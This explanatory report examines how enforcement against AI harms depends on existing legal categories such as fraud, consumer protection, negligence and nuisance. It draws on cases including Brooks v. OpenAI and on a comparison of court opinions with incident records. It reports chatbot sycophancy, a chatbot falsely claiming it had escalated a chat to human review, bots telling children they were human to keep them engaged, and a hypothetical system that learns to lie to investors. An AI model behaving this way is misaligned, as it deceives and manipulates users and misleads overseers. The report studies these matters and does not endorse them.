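# Why enforcement against AI harms follows existing crime categories rather than severity

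## What law can be used against harm done by an AI system

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone, a prosecutor, a regulator or the victim can bring a case only under a legal rule that covers what happened, known as a legal hook. Most of the hooks in use are older than the AI systems. Legislators and judges made them for fraud, computer intrusion, false advertising or defective goods. A crime or civil wrong of this kind, whose definition does not mention AI, is a legacy offence. Because these older rules determine which cases are possible, enforcement may follow them more closely than it follows severity, meaning how many people a harm reaches, how deeply it injures them and whether anyone can undo it. Most cases against AI companies are civil, so "crime categories" in the title means existing legal categories in general.

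Prosecutors can charge someone who uses AI to cause harm if the conduct fits an existing crime. In November 2026, a federal judge in Florida sentenced David Anthony Sanchez to 47 months in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026), Sanchez posed as a popular online streamer and convinced the organisers of a cryptocurrency project that the streamer would endorse it. He sent them an AI-generated recording of the streamer's voice to confirm the deal, and they transferred about $260,000. Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, neither of which depends on the voice being synthetic.

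The other case concerns Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent more than 300 hours over 21 days talking to OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to his complaint, as reported by The Logic, the chatbot affirmed his belief that he had devised a mathematical theory that could break the encryption protecting global payments. Brooks had no history of mental illness. His lawyers say in Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* that he withdrew from his family and his business and, at the chatbot's urging, wrecked his reputation by promoting the theory.

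An authority can plainly act on the first case, because it involved a thief, a sum of money and two offences that fit. Nobody stole anything from Brooks, and it is hard to name the crime. He sued OpenAI himself, under product liability, negligence and California's unfair competition law. Whether an authority could also have acted for him depends on how a lawyer characterises what the chatbot did and which body of law the lawyer then tries to apply.

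### Four failure modes

A failure mode is a recurring way in which an AI system behaves badly, whether or not any law forbids it.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of truth or of their interests. Brooks alleges in his complaint that, in one conversation, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique, according to CTV News' *Ontario man alleges ChatGPT caused delusions sues parent company OpenAI*. Sycophancy comes partly from training. Developers adjust their models using people's ratings of answers, which can reward answers that match what the rater already believes. A group of US Attorneys General (2025), the chief legal officers of states and territories, made that point in a letter to 13 AI companies. The letter had 42 signatories, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky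 Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of informing it. The Attorneys General cite chatbot messages telling children that the bot is a real human and feels abandoned, which pressured the children to stay longer. Such messages don't have to be flattering, since guilt may keep a child talking just as long as flattery.

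Model deception occurs when a model's statements create a false belief in users or developers. ProPakistani's *300 Hours with ChatGPT Drove a Man to Delusion and Paranoia* (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined Brooks's conversation and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had escalated the chat to OpenAI for human review. The law can deal much more easily with a company's own false statements about its model, because companies have long made false statements about their products.

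Persuasion at scale is the use of AI to change the opinions or choices of very many people, openly or covertly. For example, a company might tune a popular chatbot so that its answers on political questions lean one way, without disclosing this. Each answer might be defensible on its own, and no single user could identify an injury. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, has proposed treating similar conduct as unlawful. Its request for public comment describes companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends (FTC, 2026).

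These categories overlap. Brooks received flattery and a false statement in the same conversation, and his lawyers call the whole design manipulative. The categories also don't match the claims a lawyer can plead. Brooks's suit includes a claim for defective design but none for "sycophancy".

### Who can sue or prosecute, and under what

The largest division is between criminal and civil enforcement. Only the government can bring a criminal case. It must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, usually including a guilty state of mind, and it can send people to prison. Regulators, state attorneys general and private people can all bring civil cases. They only have to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and they can win money or an order but not a prison sentence.

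| Body of law | Who usually brings the case | What it can win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal offences | Public prosecutors | Prison for individuals; fines, forfeiture and restitution |
| Consumer protection | The FTC, state attorneys general and, in many states, consumers | Orders to stop, refunds, civil penalties in some circumstances |
| Negligence and product liability | Injured people or their families | Compensation, occasionally punitive damages |
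| Public nuisance | States and local governments | An order to end the nuisance, money to repair its effects |
| Data protection | Data protection authorities in Europe; the FTC and state attorneys general in the US | Fines, orders to stop collecting data or to delete it |
| Statutes written for AI | Whichever authority the statute names | Fines, orders to change or withdraw a system |

Criminal law works best when a person used the AI as a tool, as Sanchez did, or when a company's officers lied. In April 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold an AI education platform. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes an alleged scheme to mislead investors and lenders about the company's finances, which would be fraud whatever the company sold.

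A prosecutor's options are much less clear when the harmful behaviour is the model's own. A model is not a legal person, so the prosecutor has to find a guilty mind somewhere in the company. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, faced this problem when he opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a fatal university shooting. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", he said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, call the investigation one of the first public attempts by a US state to explore criminal liability for an AI developer over a user's violence. Espy (2026) reports in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* that by September Uthmeier was asking for a new law with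 criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* lists heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors among the penalties. His request suggests some doubt that a company can be held criminally liable under the present code for what its model wrote.

The Attorneys General are more optimistic about existing law. They note that in many states it is already a crime to encourage someone to commit an offence or to coerce someone into suicide, and that giving mental health advice without a licence is illegal. They write that developers "may" be accountable for such outputs. But their letter is a warning, and a court would still have to accept that a company encourages a crime when its software generates the words.

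Negligence and product liability claims do not require proof of a guilty mind. In negligence, the claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury. In strict product liability, the claimant need not prove carelessness, only that a defective design or missing warning caused the harm. Both are based on the injury, so they can cover harm from sycophancy even if no statute mentions it. Difficulties include whether software counts as a product and whether the claimant has a cognisable injury, meaning a kind of harm that a court is willing to recognise and remedy. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, lists software as a product.

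Public nuisance is an old civil wrong covering unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. It appeals to governments because they can sue over harm spread across a population without proving each person's injury separately. Florida has tried it against OpenAI, in a civil suit that also pleads consumer protection and breach of a duty of care and asks for limits on the collection of children's data. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, welcomed the suit in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), writing that "No law has an AI exemption". That is correct, but it does not establish that an existing law covers a particular harm. Florida seems to have pleaded three theories partly in case one or more of them do not apply.

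Data protection law governs what a company does with personal information. Regulators can use it to stop a chatbot company from collecting a child's data without first deciding whether the conversation harmed the child. In the EU, fines for serious breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. But the law addresses harm from conversations only indirectly, so a chatbot that handles data lawfully can still tell a user that a delusion is true.

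Statutes written for AI are the newest and most uneven group. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Colorado enacted an AI law in May 2026 which, as the FTC reads it, exposes AI companies to liability for discriminatory outcomes when their customers use the systems. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that the agency also suggests federal law may override such state laws where the two conflict, so some of the new provisions may not last. Some statutes on children and online services also apply to AI but are not confined to it. Maryland forbids companies to encourage children to act against their own best interests, and Vermont imposes a duty of care towards children.

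### The tests for deceptive and unfair practices

Consumer-protection law is the broadest of these laws. The main federal provision, Section 5 of the FTC Act, forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and states have similar statutes. Congress kept the wording vague deliberately because, as the FTC recalled in a 1980 letter to two senators, it thought any list of unfair practices would go out of date. The FTC considers AI products subject to Section 5 like any others, as noted in Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026).

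Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a practice is deceptive if it involves a material representation or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. The agency need not show that anyone was actually misled. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers whether it is likely to mislead a reasonable member of that group. A representation or omission is material if it is likely to affect what a consumer chooses or does about a product. A formal disclaimer may not be enough to correct a misleading message.

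An advertisement that calls an unsafe chatbot safe easily fits the FTC's test, but the chatbot's own statements fit it less well. It is debatable whether ChatGPT's false statement about human review was a representation by OpenAI. Brooks's main false belief was about mathematics, not about a product, though a lawyer could reply that the belief kept him using the product. The Attorneys General seem to have drafted their letter with the test in mind, since they define a "delusional output" as one that is false or "likely to mislead the user", which is very nearly the FTC's wording.

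The FTC's 2026 proposal would extend deception to the way an AI system behaves. According to Inside Privacy's summary, a company may deceive consumers if it intentionally designs a system to pursue undisclosed objectives that differ from what users reasonably expect. Hallucinations, which are errors caused by the limits of the technology, generally raise less concern. Sycophancy doesn't fit clearly into either category. Probably nobody at OpenAI meant to flatter a man into paranoia, but training a model on user approval is a design choice, and few users know about it. The proposal was written to address ideology, so applying it to flattery would mean extending it further.

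A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The company need not have made a false statement. The test can also apply to a company whose customers do the harm. In *FTC v. Neovi, Inc* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a judgment against the operators of a website that created and delivered unverified cheques. Fraudsters had abused the website for years. An enforcer could try the same argument against a developer that does little to stop criminals from using its model.

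The FTC wrote in 1980 that substantial injury usually means lost money, that unwarranted risks to health and safety may also qualify, and that emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". Footnotes add that emotional effects may count in an extreme case with clear tangible injury, and that a small harm to a large number of people may be substantial. Severity therefore matters in this body of law, which counts against the strongest version of the claim in the title. But some kinds of severe harm meet the test more easily than others. The $260,000 that Sanchez took clearly qualifies. Brooks would have a stronger case if he stressed the harm to his health and business rather than his distress. Persuasion at scale affects many people, but an enforcer would still have to identify what each of them lost.

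Brooks would also have to answer the objection that he could have closed the chat window. In other settings, the FTC has answered that some sellers obstruct free choice, for instance by using fraudulent cures to exert undue influence over seriously ill patients. The 1980 letter does not settle whether three weeks of agreement from a chatbot obstructs the free choice of an adult with no prior illness.

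Even a successful federal case may achieve little at first. The FTC (2025) explains that it can obtain orders and injunctions, but that civil penalties typically require a breach of an earlier order or a specific rule. It can also seek penalties from a company that actually knew the FTC had ruled the practice unlawful in a contested proceeding, even if the company was not a party to it. To win compensation for consumers after an administrative order, the FTC must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. These conditions are easier to meet for a familiar kind of fraud than for a type of AI failure that no tribunal has yet ruled unlawful.

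## How a harm becomes a case, and where it drops out

Most harms never reach a court or a regulator, whether or not an AI system was involved. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), the classic account of why, divides the path from injury to dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. People name an injury when they realise that an experience harmed them, blame when they hold someone else at fault, and claim when they ask that party for a remedy. If the party refuses, the claim becomes a dispute. Felstiner and colleagues note that most grievances disappear before they reach any institution.

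A harm becomes a case only if someone finds a law that covers it, can prove what that law requires, and persuades a lawyer or a public office to spend time on it. AI harms drop out at each step, often for different reasons.

Ruth owns a bakery and keeps her books in an app with a built-in chatbot. The app's maker rents the underlying model from a larger AI company. For six weeks Ruth asks the chatbot about opening a second shop, and it calls her plan exceptional. When she mentions that her accountant thinks the rent is too high, it replies that accountants tend to be timid and that founders should trust their instincts. Ruth signs a lease, puts in $90,000 of savings and closes the second shop eight months later.

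### Naming, blaming and claiming

Ruth knows that she lost $90,000, but she doesn't think anyone injured her, because new shops fail all the time. Felstiner and colleagues describe shipyard workers who took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing asbestos insulation. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when workers began to see their breathlessness as a problem.

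Sycophancy is probably harder to notice than breathlessness, because it is pleasant. Ruth enjoyed the conversations, and she has never seen the answers that a franker model would have given her. Covert persuasion is harder still to notice, since it works best on people who don't know that anyone is trying to influence them. Some users are also in no condition to judge. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) applies that rate to 900 million weekly users and gets 630,000 people. The estimate doesn't separate people whom ChatGPT harmed from people who were already ill, but it suggests that a company can sometimes see signs of trouble in its logs that users would miss.

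Suppose Ruth reads a news story about sycophantic chatbots, rereads her own conversations and recognises the pattern. She may still blame herself, because she signed the lease against her accountant's advice. Felstiner and colleagues report that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury, and less likely to complain if they do.

If Ruth looks for someone else to blame, she finds two companies. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, lists several more that might be involved in an AI product, including whoever supplied the training data and whoever adapted the model for a particular task. It is often unclear which of them owes the user a duty of care. Courts do not always dismiss claims against the more distant company. Hilbert notes that Google remained a defendant in a lawsuit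 over a teenager's suicide because it had allegedly contributed the foundational technology while knowing the risks.

Ruth writes to the app's maker, which answers that its terms of use warn customers to check the chatbot's advice. She now has a dispute, which she takes to a lawyer. Felstiner and colleagues cite research on consumer complaints in which lawyers typically persuaded clients that the grievance was minor, had no remedy or was not worth pursuing. Advice to drop the matter may be sound for Ruth, because a lawyer working for a third of the winnings would get at most $30,000, which might not pay for an expert to explain how the model was trained.

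The number of harms that drop out at these early stages can fall quickly once a case becomes public. After a woman in Chicago described on television how she had won damages from the police for a strip search, hundreds of women called the station with similar stories. Press coverage of cases like Allan Brooks's may be having a similar effect on chatbot users.

### Finding a law

Ruth's lawyer can draw on some duties that already exist under state law, which state attorneys general listed when they wrote to AI companies in 2025. According to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), these include duties to warn users of risks, to avoid selling defective products and to refrain from unfair or deceptive practices. But each duty has conditions, and Ruth could fail to meet them for reasons unrelated to how much she lost. For example, some state consumer statutes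 protect only people who buy something for personal use, and Ruth bought the app for her business.

A state has more freedom to argue several legal theories at once. Quartz (2026) reported that Florida's civil complaint against OpenAI contains at least ten counts, but a court still has to accept one of them. Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Visible to the Court*, from US federal court opinions, that outcomes depend less on where AI has caused harm than on which harms existing statutes recognise.

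Criminal law has a stricter limit, the legality principle. A court may punish someone only for conduct that was a crime when it took place. Lawyers usually understand this to mean that legislators cannot criminalise past conduct, that a statute must describe an offence clearly enough for people to know what it forbids, and that judges should not extend an offence to conduct that merely resembles it. The US Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws, and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar ban.

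The principle protects people from being punished for acts that the government outlawed only afterwards. It also makes criminal law slow to respond, since legislators usually have to see a new kind of harm before they can write an offence for it, and the offence then covers only later conduct. The shooting at Florida State University took place in April 2025. WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that James Uthmeier asked for a new law in September 2026. Even if Florida's legislature agrees, prosecutors can't apply the new offence to the shooting. They have to use the existing rule, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may count as a principal, which means the law treats them as having committed it.

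Civil courts have more freedom to recognise a new duty and apply it to past events. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a snail in it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the manufacturer could owe her a duty of care even though she had no contract with it, and applied that ruling to a bottle sold four years earlier. A judge who wanted to recognise a duty not to ruin customers by flattering them could, in principle, do so in Ruth's own case. This is one reason so much of the legal action over chatbots is civil.

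Legislators often fill gaps in the criminal law by adding offences. *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (Stuntz, 2001) explains this by the incentives of legislators and prosecutors. Legislators get credit for acting against a crime that alarms voters, and they rarely face consequences for drafting a statute too broadly. Prosecutors benefit from having many overlapping offences because they can charge whichever is easiest to prove and press the defendant to plead guilty. Stuntz concludes that prosecutors are the real lawmakers, and that the definitions of crimes have much less influence on who goes to prison than people suppose.

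Huigens (2002), in *What Is and Is Not Pathological in Criminal Law*, accepts much of this description but argues that the trend is either not pathological or pathological for a reason Stuntz missed. In *Reply*, Stuntz takes Huigens to be saying that extra offences may be a harmless way for the public to make symbolic statements, and he disagrees. Both assume that prosecutors have wide discretion.

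If they are right, the claim in this report's title is too strong for some kinds of harm. When a prosecutor can choose from a dozen fraud statutes, no single statute is much of a constraint, and other factors, possibly including severity, can decide which cases go ahead. But this argument applies only where prosecutors have many statutes to choose from. They could charge David Anthony Sanchez, who had faked a streamer's voice, with both money laundering and identity theft, but a prosecutor who read Ruth's conversations would struggle to find a single offence.

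### Proving the act and the mental state

The act is often easy to prove, because chatbots leave a written record. In the Florida shooting, court filings show more than 200 AI messages in evidence against the accused gunman, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Ruth has her logs too, but each message from the chatbot looks like ordinary encouragement when read alone. To show that the model flatters people systematically, her lawyer would need many other users' conversations, which the company holds. Asking the model the same questions again may not help, since it can answer differently each time and the company may have replaced it.

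The mental state is much harder to prove. A model is not a legal person, so the knowledge or intent must be that of a person or company. The Law Commission worries about "liability gaps", where an AI system causes harm and no person is liable. In its example from financial law, a company lets an AI system write to investors with no human checking the messages. The system learns that investors sign more often when it makes false claims, so it makes them. Under the relevant British statute, the company commits an offence only if it knew that the statements were false or was reckless about it. No employee knew, and recklessness requires the company to have been aware of the risk and to have taken it unreasonably. That may be hard to show if the system had been well tested, so possibly nobody has committed a crime even though the investors have lost their money.

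Uthmeier faces a version of this problem. To convict someone as a principal in Florida, prosecutors ordinarily have to prove that the person consciously intended the crime to take place, and it is very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting. His office has subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials on threats to harm others, Newsday reported, presumably to find out what people there knew and decided. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company was not responsible for the attack.

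Some lawyers think the gaps matter less in practice than in theory. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of a statement of the current law in Britain, pointed out in the Law Gazette that in most real examples someone has decided to deploy the AI for a purpose, and that this decision causes the harm. In Ruth's case, the app's maker would have made that decision. This identifies whom to sue, but it doesn't establish what the maker knew about the model's flattery.

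Hilbert goes further and argues that human intention is present at every stage of an AI system. People choose what the system optimises for, select its training data, decide where to deploy it and write the prompts. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with a huge number of sides. The manufacturer doesn't choose any particular roll but does choose how to weight the die, and is responsible for the kinds of result that the weighting makes foreseeable. How much each party is to blame then depends on what it knew or should have known, on a scale from purpose through knowledge and recklessness to negligence.

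Intent arguments of this kind would help Ruth in a negligence claim, where her lawyer could say that a company should expect flattery from a model it trains on user approval. They would help a criminal prosecutor much less, because most serious offences require at least recklessness, and the investor example shows that a company can deliberately choose a design without being aware of the statement that caused the harm.

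### Proving the injury and the cause

Ruth lost money, and her claim would do well under consumer-protection law. But in most US states, negligence and product liability claims generally don't cover purely financial losses, with some exceptions, such as for professional advice. If the failed shop had given Ruth a psychiatric illness, she might have a stronger product liability claim and a weaker consumer-protection one. Either way, her lawyer has to describe what happened in terms of the injury that the chosen law covers.

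Diffuse injuries are harder to turn into cases. Florida's complaint alleges that users "have lost critical thinking skills", in the same sentence as suicides and mass shootings. If that is true of millions of people, the total harm could be very large, but few of them could prove how well they would think if they had never used a chatbot. A class action, in which many people sue together, is the usual remedy for small, widespread losses, but it works best when everyone was harmed in the same way, and chatbot users have all had different conversations.

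The claimant then has to show that the defendant caused the injury. The Law Commission sets out the usual tests: the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, no intervening cause broke the chain between them, and the harm was reasonably foreseeable. A thief who empties a bank account causes the loss directly. Ruth, however, chose to sign the lease after the chatbot advised her, and the companies will say that her decision was the real cause of her loss. They can also point to the rent, the location and the accountant's warning.

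Foreseeability may be less of an obstacle than it seems. In the commission's example, a household robot injures an infant although it had never hurt anyone in a huge number of tests. Even a very small risk can be foreseeable in negligence, and the exact way the harm happens need not be. The manufacturer might still escape liability by showing that it took every reasonable precaution. A developer that has read the research on sycophancy would struggle to argue that flattery was unforeseeable, so its liability would probably depend on whether it had taken those precautions.

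The but-for test can defeat valid claims, however well they are argued. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million small-business owners use the app. Without the chatbot, 20,000 of them would have made a ruinous investment. With it, 30,000 do, so the chatbot has ruined 10,000 people. But if nothing distinguishes them from the other 20,000, each of the 30,000 claimants can show only a one-in-three chance that the chatbot was responsible. A civil claimant must show a chance greater than one in two, so all 30,000 could lose, including the 10,000 the chatbot ruined.

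A public nuisance claim could avoid this problem, since the state would need to prove only the 10,000 extra losses. As other remedies, Hilbert suggests that courts could presume a product was defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company proves otherwise, or that an industry could pay into a common fund. About 60% of awards from the US vaccine injury fund come through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury.

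### An office with a fixed budget

Suppose Ruth gives up on suing and complains to her state's attorney general. The office may not pursue her complaint even if it is sound. Felstiner and colleagues observe that enforcement agencies discourage disputes when short of staff, and sometimes favour disputes that enhance the agency's prestige.

Landes (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of the Courts*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, models this choice mathematically. A prosecutor has a fixed budget B and n possible cases. In case i, the probability of conviction is pᵢ, which rises with the resources Rᵢ that the prosecutor spends on it, and the sentence on conviction is Sᵢ. The prosecutor chooses the spending on each case to maximise

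p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + … + pₙSₙ

while keeping total spending within B. The solution is to spend on each case until the last dollar adds the same amount of expected sentence everywhere. Cases get nothing if no effort would give them a decent chance of conviction, or if the sentence would be negligible. The prosecutor also picks whichever charge gives the highest expected sentence, which fits Stuntz's account well.

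Severity enters this model only through the sentence, S. Landes weights convictions by sentence because a prosecutor who only counted them would be willing to drop a murder charge in return for a guilty plea to a traffic violation. Landes also argues that the rule is good for society if sentences reflect how seriously the community regards each offence. That may be roughly true for murder and robbery, since legislatures have had centuries to adjust the sentences. A harm that matches no offence carries no sentence, so it has no weight in the model, however bad it is.

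Three invented cases show what can happen. For simplicity, each has a fixed cost and a fixed probability of winning, instead of a probability that rises with spending. The units are arbitrary. The score is the probability of winning times the penalty, divided by the cost.

| Invented case | Probability of winning | Penalty | Cost | Score | True harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft using a cloned voice | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
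| Computer break-in using AI | 0.3 | 10 | 5 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Sycophancy affecting many users | 0.05 | 1 | 10 | 0.005 | 100 |

The ranking by score is the reverse of the ranking by harm. An office with a budget of 10 would pursue the theft and the break-in but not the sycophancy case.

I chose

 the figures to produce this reversal, and real cases need not line up so neatly. Still, the arithmetic shows which of the obstacles matters most. Even if the office were certain to win the sycophancy case, the score would rise only to 0.1, which is still the lowest of the three. The low penalty is what keeps it there. If penalties matched the true harm, the scores would be 0.4 for the theft, 0.6 for the break-in and 0.5 for the sycophancy case. An office with a budget of 10 would then do best by spending all of it on sycophancy, for an expected penalty of 5, against 3.8 from the other two together.

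*Economic Analysis of the Prosecutor* (Koenig, 1981) assumes a different kind of prosecutor, who tries to minimise the social loss from crime within a budget and the rules of procedure. This prosecutor would do something close to that second calculation, and would care about harm directly, but could still bring only cases for which a law exists.

In Landes's model, the defendant's spending matters too, because it lowers the probability of conviction. A large AI company can afford a far better defence than someone like Sanchez, who pleaded guilty. Prosecutors like guilty pleas because they free resources for other cases. Landes reports that in US federal courts in 1967, 73% of defendants pleaded guilty and only 13% went to trial.

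### Elections, publicity and outside lawyers

Landes was describing criminal prosecutors, but most enforcement over AI is civil. A regulator may care more about setting a precedent or changing a product than about the size of the penalty. Winning one case about a sycophantic chatbot could affect how every developer trains its models, and a score based on that case alone leaves out this wider effect.

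Career concerns can also affect which cases prosecutors bring. *Convictions versus Conviction Rates*, by Rasmusen, Raghav and Ramseyer, models a prosecutor who values the conviction rate and unrelated personal goals as well as the number of convictions. Concern for the rate makes weak cases even less attractive. In the invented example, an office that brought only the theft case would expect to win 80% of the time, but bringing all three would lower that to about 38%. The paper suggests that case selection may help to explain why Japanese courts convicted 98.4% of defendants who contested their guilt in 2004, compared with 83% in US federal courts in 2003. Japan had about 1,200 prosecutors and the United States 32,000, so Japanese prosecutors may have been dropping all but their strongest cases.

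Publicity can also lead prosecutors to take cases they are likely to lose. Voters in most US states elect their attorney general, and such cases may still be popular. Landes allows for this by multiplying the sentence by a "notoriety factor" when a trial would bring the prosecutor attention. The factor would have to be 800 for the invented sycophancy case to match the theft, but real decisions are less mechanical. Under the basic model, Uthmeier should have left OpenAI alone, since a criminal case against it would be expensive and hard to win. He opened an investigation anyway, after a shooting that received national attention. This is evidence that severity can influence enforcement directly when the harm is sudden and visible. People in Ruth's position have less reason to expect this, because their losses are spread over thousands of unremarkable business failures.

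Outside lawyers can also ease the limits of a tight budget. States have sometimes hired private firms that take their fee from the winnings, most famously in the tobacco litigation of the 1990s, so the office itself pays little. Injured people can also hire a private firm themselves. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) reports that Matt Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, started a law firm and soon sued OpenAI and Microsoft for a 49-year-old woman who says that long use of ChatGPT caused her severe psychiatric harm.

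A law firm that is paid a share of the damages will rank cases by how much money a court might award, which can be closer to the true harm than a statutory penalty is. But the firm still needs an injury that a court will recognise, and it has a reason to prefer money to other remedies. Felstiner and colleagues note that some victims of defective products want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product, but the courts offer them compensation, and their lawyers encourage them to take it because the fee comes out of it.

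## What court and regulator records show beside incident records

Testing whether enforcement follows legal categories requires comparing the cases people bring with the harms that occur. Courts and regulators publish much of the record of cases. Harms are recorded only roughly, in incident databases, which are public collections of reports of AI causing or nearly causing harm. Yu and Hutson compared the two kinds of record for US federal courts and concluded that existing statutes matter more than where AI does harm, which is close to the claim in this report's title.

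### What federal judges write about

Yu and Hutson searched GovInfo, the US government's official document repository, for judges' written explanations of their rulings, called opinions, about artificial intelligence or machine learning. They kept the 727 opinions with the search term in the first ten pages. One author read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559 from 2006 to April 2026. The team developed a list of topics using small random batches, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 label the rest. When two people checked 50 of the labels, agreement was 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

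| Topic | Opinions | Published share | Share without legal proceedings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | 27.1% | – |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 28.8% | 39.5% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 18.3% | 25.1% |
| Data protection | 43 | 9.2% | 12.6% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 8.1% | 11.1% |
| Justice and equity | 22 | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| Anti-competition | 18 | 3.8% | 5.3% |

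The study gives its topic shares as percentages of 469 opinions, but its topic counts add up to 559. The counts match the percentages for every topic except legal proceedings, where the text gives 217 opinions but 27.1% of 469 is 127. The 217 is probably a typo for 127. For harms outside the courtroom, a better base is the 342 opinions left after excluding legal proceedings, which the study also uses for its litigant percentages.

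In most of the 217 opinions on legal proceedings, the judge objected to AI-written documents that a party had filed. Naming, blaming and claiming take almost no effort here because the judge suffers the nuisance, already has the evidence and can impose a sanction without waiting for a complaint. It would be hard to argue that careless filings are the worst thing AI has done, so their place at the top of the list suggests that ease of enforcement matters a lot.

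Intellectual property comes next, and many of these disputes are between companies. In 57 of the 135 opinions, one owner of an AI system sued another, typically over a patent, a trademark or a trade secret. In another 29, people whose work was used to train a model sued its owner. The "harmful conduct" category, which covers negligence, distress and similar injuries, accounts for only 38 opinions. Most of Allan Brooks's claims against OpenAI would belong there.

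People also bring claims under statutes that have little to do with what upset them. In *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, the defendant allegedly sent voters automated calls that used AI to imitate Joe Biden's voice. The plaintiffs relied on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which regulates automated calls whether or not they contain a lie. Facial recognition and similar technologies appear in 25 opinions, 23 of them about privacy, and one Illinois statute on biometric data recurs throughout because it lets individuals sue. Yu and Hutson suggest that plaintiffs often challenge how a company collected data or advertised its product, even when the harm came later, because the law on those earlier steps is clearer and sometimes offers fixed damages.

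The opinions are a poor record of public enforcement, though. Government bodies were plaintiffs in only 21 of the 342. There may be no written opinion when a defendant pleads guilty, as the voice-cloning fraudster David Anthony Sanchez did, or when a company settles early or sends its customers to private arbitration. State courts, where state attorneys general often sue, are missing. The search also missed opinions that refer only to an "algorithm", and a long lawsuit can be counted several times because it can produce several opinions.

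Generative AI was at issue in 44 of the 342 opinions, and 25 of those date from 2025. General-purpose chatbots account for less than 5%. Lawsuits take years to produce much case law, so the absence of sycophancy claims from these opinions is weak evidence that judges would reject one.

### Opinions beside incidents

Yu and Hutson took their data on harms from the AI Incident Database as it stood on 16 March 2026. The shares they report imply about 988 incidents. The database sorts incidents by a taxonomy of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and a single coder matched the taxonomy's categories to the topics of the opinions.

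Court opinions and incident records differ widely in the harms they cover. Intellectual property dominates the opinions, while the nearest incident category, the devaluation of human effort, has two entries. The safety, failures and limitations of AI systems make up 26% of incidents and have no clear counterpart among the court topics. Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale make up another 8.5% and have no counterpart either. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups account for 14.9% of incidents and 4.7% of opinions on the published base, a roughly threefold difference. On the base of 342, the share of opinions rises to 6.4%, and the difference falls to a little over twofold.

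Part of this difference comes from how the records are classified rather than from gaps in the law. The incident categories often describe how a system failed, whereas the court topics describe the wrong the plaintiff alleges, and the same event can fit both. In *Mansfield v. Norfolk Southern*, for example, the plaintiffs said that a railway relied on AI to monitor its tracks instead of putting up fences or other physical protection. Yu and Hutson count the case as harmful conduct, but someone entering it in an incident database might well have chosen system failure. Discrimination can also appear under another heading, as when the FTC pursued IntelliVision over its claim that its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias.

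The gap for disinformation is harder to dismiss, because few of the people it reaches can show that it injured them. The robocalls imitating Biden's voice reached a judge only because they were made by telephone, which existing law regulates.

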